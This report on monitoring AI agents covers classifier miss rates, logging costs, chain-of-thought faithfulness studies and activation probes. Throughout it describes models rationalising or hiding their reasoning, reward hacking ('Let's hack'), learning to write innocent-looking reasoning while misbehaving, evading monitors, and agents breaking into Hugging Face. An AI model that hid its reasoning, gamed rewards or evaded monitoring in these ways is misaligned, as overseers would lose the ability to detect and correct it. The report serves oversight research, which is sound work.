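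Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic's changes in response reduced the miss rate on these attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the risky actions in a separate outside test, which used 128 scenarios that were deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted. Many of the missed actions were file edits that auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Anthropic had also found the classifier to be weakest when the user's permission was unclear, so the 81 per cent figure does not estimate the miss rate in everyday use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

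### What monitoring costs

The delay a check adds depends mostly on whether it calls a language model. AgentSpec's conditions take milliseconds, but ShieldAgent needs about half a minute. Running a lightweight check on everything and a more demanding one only on the few suspicious cases considerably reduces the computation needed. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of another classifier, which screens the text its models produce, from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent.

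Logging is harder to cut back. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive, and the data are held by several companies that do not share them. They point out that network engineers faced a similar problem and began recording only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling can show general trends, but a monitor that received data on only one refund in a thousand could not keep a running total. Rules about sequences require a complete record of the events they cover, so a company has to choose its rules before it decides what to leave out of the log.

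Reading the logs also costs money. A language model that checks stored sessions against policies may have to reread each session for every policy. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes writing a reusable summary of each session once, before anyone knows which policies the session will be checked against. This saves rereading, but the check can't use details that the summary omits.

Human review is the hardest overhead to reduce. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 ordinary actions a day that need checking, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of them. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need more than 13 hours to clear the day's 400 false alarms. Anthropic avoids much of this work by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes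 back to asking the user to approve actions.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on the agents that could do the most harm, so an agent that checks loan applications would be monitored more closely than one that summarises meetings. But the risk depends on an agent's access as well as its task. If the meeting agent can send email, it can leak what people said in the meeting.

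## Checking a language model's stated reasoning

Anthropic's classifier for coding agents ignores the agent's explanations so that they can't sway it. Other monitors read the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The chain of thought can sway these monitors, but it may also show why the agent is about to do something, which a list of tool calls does not.

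### What a check on reasons adds

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers. It should pay an invoice only after matching it to an order and a delivery record. An invoice arrives and the agent pays it, for a good reason or a bad one:

| Why the agent paid | The invoice was genuine | The invoice was fake |
|---|---|---|
| It matched an order and a delivery record | Nothing is wrong | Somebody forged the delivery record |
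| The email was marked "urgent" | The agent was lucky | The agent fell for a trick |

An action check with its own evidence, such as a call to the warehouse, can tell genuine invoices from fake ones. But it passes an agent that pays a genuine invoice because the email was marked urgent. That agent will probably also pay the next fake invoice marked urgent, and a reason check could flag the problem before any money is lost. Making the agent look up the order first would not fully solve this, since it could still pay because of the word "urgent".

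An agent might pay a fake invoice because somebody forged the delivery record or because the word "urgent" swayed it. The company loses the same amount either way, but it has to secure its records in the first case and change the agent in the second. A reason check would not catch the forgery, because the agent reasoned soundly from a false belief, like the robot that misheard "no" as "go".

Checking an agent's reasons can also stop a bad action earlier. When a shop's agent splits a large refund into $60 pieces, a running total stops only the second piece, but a monitor that reads the agent's plan can stop the first. The monitor can also allow two $60 refunds on one order when the agent makes them because two items arrived broken.

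### When a record of reasons can be trusted

These benefits require that the system records its reasons, that the record includes the ones that matter, and that the recorded reasons determine the action.

A BDI agent meets all three largely by design, because it chooses its plans using the same stored beliefs and goals that an inspector reads. If an engineer deletes the belief that the resident acknowledged the reminder, the care robot's plan for reporting a broken promise no longer applies. Formal proofs about an agent's intentions rely on this connection, but it covers only the symbolic part of the system. If an image classifier supplies the belief that the pill is still in the box, the record contains the belief but not what in the image produced it.

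A language model's chain of thought seems to offer something similar. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak recalled that ten years ago, researchers expected to judge neural-network agents only by their behaviour, without any insight into their "goals, beliefs and plans". Those are close to what a BDI agent stores.

A language model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, taking what it has written so far as input for the next token. No interpreter then executes the chain of thought. The text can influence the action, but so can the original prompt, through computation that leaves no trace in the text. The model's design therefore does not guarantee that the text states what drives the action, or that it has any effect on the action.

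Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation behind the answer. Each needs its own test:

| Failure | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer and then writes an argument for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
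| Scaffolding | Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Change or remove steps, and see whether performance drops as expected |
| Hidden encoding | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

Researchers have tested models' stated reasoning by altering it for several years. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The results can be ambiguous. For example, if removing a step doesn't change the answer, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

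### Hints that models did not mention

The best-known evidence of rationalisation comes from tests in which researchers slip an answer into the question as a hint. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Models usually chose the hinted answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

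In one case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4 and included some invented arithmetic. Analysis of the network's internals showed that these steps had little effect on the answer, which came from the hint. Someone who checked only the derivation would have looked for a mistake in the trigonometry.

These are old models, and the percentages depend heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's test. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's special training in reasoning, mentioned hints only 7 per cent of the time in Chua and Evans's study. The tests can show that a text is incomplete because it leaves out a decisive hint, but they can't rule out that a text mentioning the hint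 misdescribes how the model used it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. It can't have reasoned its way to both answers from the same facts. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

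### Why the text is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that people should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation unless they have verified it in some other way. They require an explanation to be sound, to affect the conclusion, and to disclose everything relevant that did. Their examples show models breaking each requirement:

- **Soundness.** A model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.
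- **Effect on the conclusion.** Researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an argument that the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answers 12.
- **Completeness.** To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined stored patterns for adding numbers of roughly that size with features that carry out the addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

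The researchers suggest that the problem may be built into transformer networks, which process information along many paths at once, while a text describes one step after another. Even an account meant to be accurate would then omit most of the paths. They concede that much of the evidence for this comes from small models and may not apply to large ones.

Papers on autonomous systems often wrongly present a model's chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did this, and that 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems did. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign. If the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers may investigate the wrong fault.

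### Why the text can still be informative

A monitor may not need a full explanation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that some tasks force a model to write down part of its reasoning. A transformer processes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, from first to last. A late layer's result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes text and reads it back. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

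A model may recall the product of two small numbers in a single pass, but to multiply two ten-digit numbers it would probably have to write down partial results. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the gravest risks, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, to require planning that the model must also write down. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't need to, and training could remove this tendency.

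The argument does not guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, or that the text includes the incriminating part of the reasoning. The text is readable by default because models learn from human language. The researchers also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once companies trust agents with high-stakes tasks in which a single step can do damage.

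METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It repeated Anthropic's experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, but changed the questions and the clues. Models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, so METR used hard mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model being tested had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue.

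The clues Anthropic had used were so simple that every model could understand them without writing anything. METR wrote 131 new ones of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, so a model had to work out that the phrase has 54 characters to get 4,056. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1 per cent or less when it had to answer at once.

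Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which required the model to acknowledge the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR would count this as faithful because the steps are visible, even though the model gives a false account of where they came from. By the stricter standard, models were unreliable even on complex clues.

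METR also tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect the use of a clue. It gave o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. The detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of the honest ones. It caught about 99 per cent of the runs that used even the easiest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge.

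This is strong evidence against dismissing chain of thought, but the test was favourable in two ways. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them follow the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. The problems were also too hard for the models to solve, so a correct answer without a valid derivation was suspicious. A payment agent swayed by the word "urgent" gives no such sign, because paying an invoice doesn't require a difficult derivation.

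The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the experiment, where runs that used a clue were common. If 100 of every 100,000 runs involved misbehaviour, a detector with these error rates would flag about 99 of them along with about 3,800 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real.

METR and Barez et al. disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they want to use a model's stated reasoning for different purposes. A monitor that decides whether to pause an agent needs only enough text to detect a problem. But an investigator who has to establish why the agent refused someone a loan needs the actual reasons, and a plausible account that leaves one out could be worse than no account.

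A chain of thought is therefore most useful for catching elaborate plans. An agent that splits payments over several weeks to escape an audit has a lot to keep track of, and probably has to write some of it down. Reading the chain of thought is much less dependable for catching a right action done for a bad reason, because a bias or a suggestive word can change a decision without any written reasoning. An action check misses these cases too, since the action itself is right.

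### Whether the monitor understands what it reads

A faithful chain of thought helps little if the monitor misjudges it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline.

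In one test, three models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, which is all a human judge would have needed. On one model's analyses, the jury agreed with the human labels 42 per cent of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have agreed 53 per cent of the time. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

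One analysis contained the false claim that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null character, so the copies fit. The analysis relied on the assumption that the copying functions would continue past it. The jury unanimously accepted the argument, but two human reviewers rejected it.

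The reasoning was readable and relevant, but the jury failed because it did not check a plausible technical claim against the code. Two humans given the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was hard but feasible. Stricter instructions did not help, because the jury then labelled almost nothing as correct. The test covered fewer than 60 cases per model, and the jury had to judge whether an analysis was right, which is harder than noticing that an agent has written down a plan to cheat.

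Researchers can find out whether reading the reasoning helps by comparing a monitor that has it with one that sees only the actions. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) made this comparison using agents that carried out an extra task the monitor had not been told to expect. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag 5 per cent of innocent runs. Without GPT-5's reasoning, the monitors caught it 52 per cent of the time on average. With the reasoning, they caught it 80 per cent of the time. (The summary at the top of METR's post puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, which does not match these figures.)

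The reasoning probably helped because some of the extra tasks, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, left little to see in the actions except a number in a file. Access to reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which could have left out what mattered, or because the monitors already caught the model very often without them. The study used only six main tasks and nine extra ones, so the exact figures may not hold for other work.

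A comparison like this is necessary because a monitor can succeed without information from the reasoning. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule based only on the final answers did equally well.

A real incident also suggests that reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. Nobody can test that claim on the original event, but it shows how much OpenAI relies on this kind of monitor.

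### Training that teaches a model to hide its reasons

Models have often been frank in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. They also cite 2025 work by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI as evidence that monitors can catch more by reading this reasoning than by looking at actions alone.

Baker's group also found a serious problem with using the monitor's verdicts in training. As Barez and colleagues summarise the result, when developers made the verdict part of the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. The reasoning text changed because the penalty applied to it. A BDI agent has no equivalent weakness, because a programmer who removes a bad reason from a plan also changes when the agent will use that plan.

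Developers can therefore use the monitor to detect misbehaviour but have to be careful about training on its verdicts. Korbak and colleagues warn that weaker pressure, such as rewarding short reasoning or penalising offensive language in it, could have a similar effect. Rewarding only the final answer for looking good may also change the reasoning, because the same parts of the network help produce both. Showing the reasoning to customers could add pressure to make it look safe.

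They would accept training the reasoning directly if it dramatically improved behaviour with only a small loss of monitorability. Such training might make a model reason more safely. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, shares the underlying worry. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls monitorability fragile and recommends that developers measure it and consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

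### The newest models

Those measurements got worse in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to an extract from the system card (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks) in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline appeared at most lengths of output, even when the monitor had the full record of a run.

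The other leading developers have published related findings, which Davies and Bearman collected:

| Model | Monitorability | Control over its own reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially lower than in earlier models | Substantially higher than in GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | More difficult than in past models, but the text is still legible and informative | No higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the text |
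| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models | Slightly higher than in Mythos Preview with the best prompt |

A model that can control its stated reasoning on request could also use that control to mislead a monitor. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of this ability rose from 16.1 per cent in Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. Davies and Bearman point out that the ability alone does not make a model's reasoning unfaithful, since the model might never use it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI's testers instructed it to.

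According to the system card, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, Astra can also complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without a chain of thought. This weakens the argument from necessity, which depends on what a particular model can do without writing out its reasoning. A clue that forced Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out its reasoning in METR's 2025 experiment might be trivial for Astra, so the result of three unfaithful runs in 21,272 may not apply to Astra.

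OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Its tests also suggest that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability has also fallen. The model may have misbehaved less, or it may have left less evidence for the monitor to flag. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that it behaves better, but the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. It has nevertheless extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools outside the company.

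Some of the decline may come from the model's design. Press reports claim that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. The loop would let results from late layers return to early ones without being written out as text, which would remove the bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues relied on. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

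Outsiders can't yet compare the developers' results, since each company chooses its own tests and runs them privately. Davies and Bearman propose that every developer report five things: whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the model's basic design, how legible the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor beyond what the actions show. Each of the five already appears in at least one of the three companies' reports, but no company reports them all.

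Publication may not be enough to stop the decline. OpenAI drew heavy criticism for Astra's results but released the model anyway. Some stated reasoning is also becoming harder to read. When OpenAI described one case of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language "translations" of their reasoning next to the original.

### Evidence from inside the network

A language model computes its answer in its activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it runs, and its chain of thought may not describe that computation. If researchers could read the model's reasons in the activations, a monitor would not have to trust the text. By studying activations, researchers traced the steps that contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it added 36 and 59, and found that it had not carried the one, although it said it had.

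A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something in a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations as it reread its own analyses of computer code. The probes recognised quite reliably whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability, but a classifier given only the text did about as well. Because the text was part of the model's input, the probes may have detected the content of the text rather than what had led the model to its answer.

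The researchers then tested whether the activations affected the model's verdicts. They set the pattern that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability to its average value and had the model analyse the code again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they interfered with random patterns. This suggests that the pattern influences the model's verdicts, but the difference is small and its statistical significance is only borderline (p = 0.051).

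In an experiment with hints from an authority, researchers tried seven methods of locating a compact mechanism that made the model change its answer, and none succeeded. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may not be sensitive enough to find it. Networks often have several routes to the same result, and Barez and colleagues describe how one route can take over when researchers block another. So if removing a reason doesn't change the model's answer, that reason may still have played a part.

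For now, a language model's activations are weaker evidence of its reasons than a BDI agent's beliefs and intentions are of that agent's reasons, because a probe usually shows only that the network contains some information, not that the information drove the decision. Barez and colleagues add that current methods take a lot of computing power, may not scale to larger models, and can be hard even for experts to interpret.

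A monitor could still use a probe to check the stated reasoning. If a reliable probe indicated that the payment agent had detected signs of fraud while describing the invoice as routine in its chain of thought, the mismatch would be a good reason to hold the payment, even if nobody could explain it. A company that rents the model from a provider could not run this check alone, because it would need access to the model's activations, and providers often release only a summary of the reasoning.
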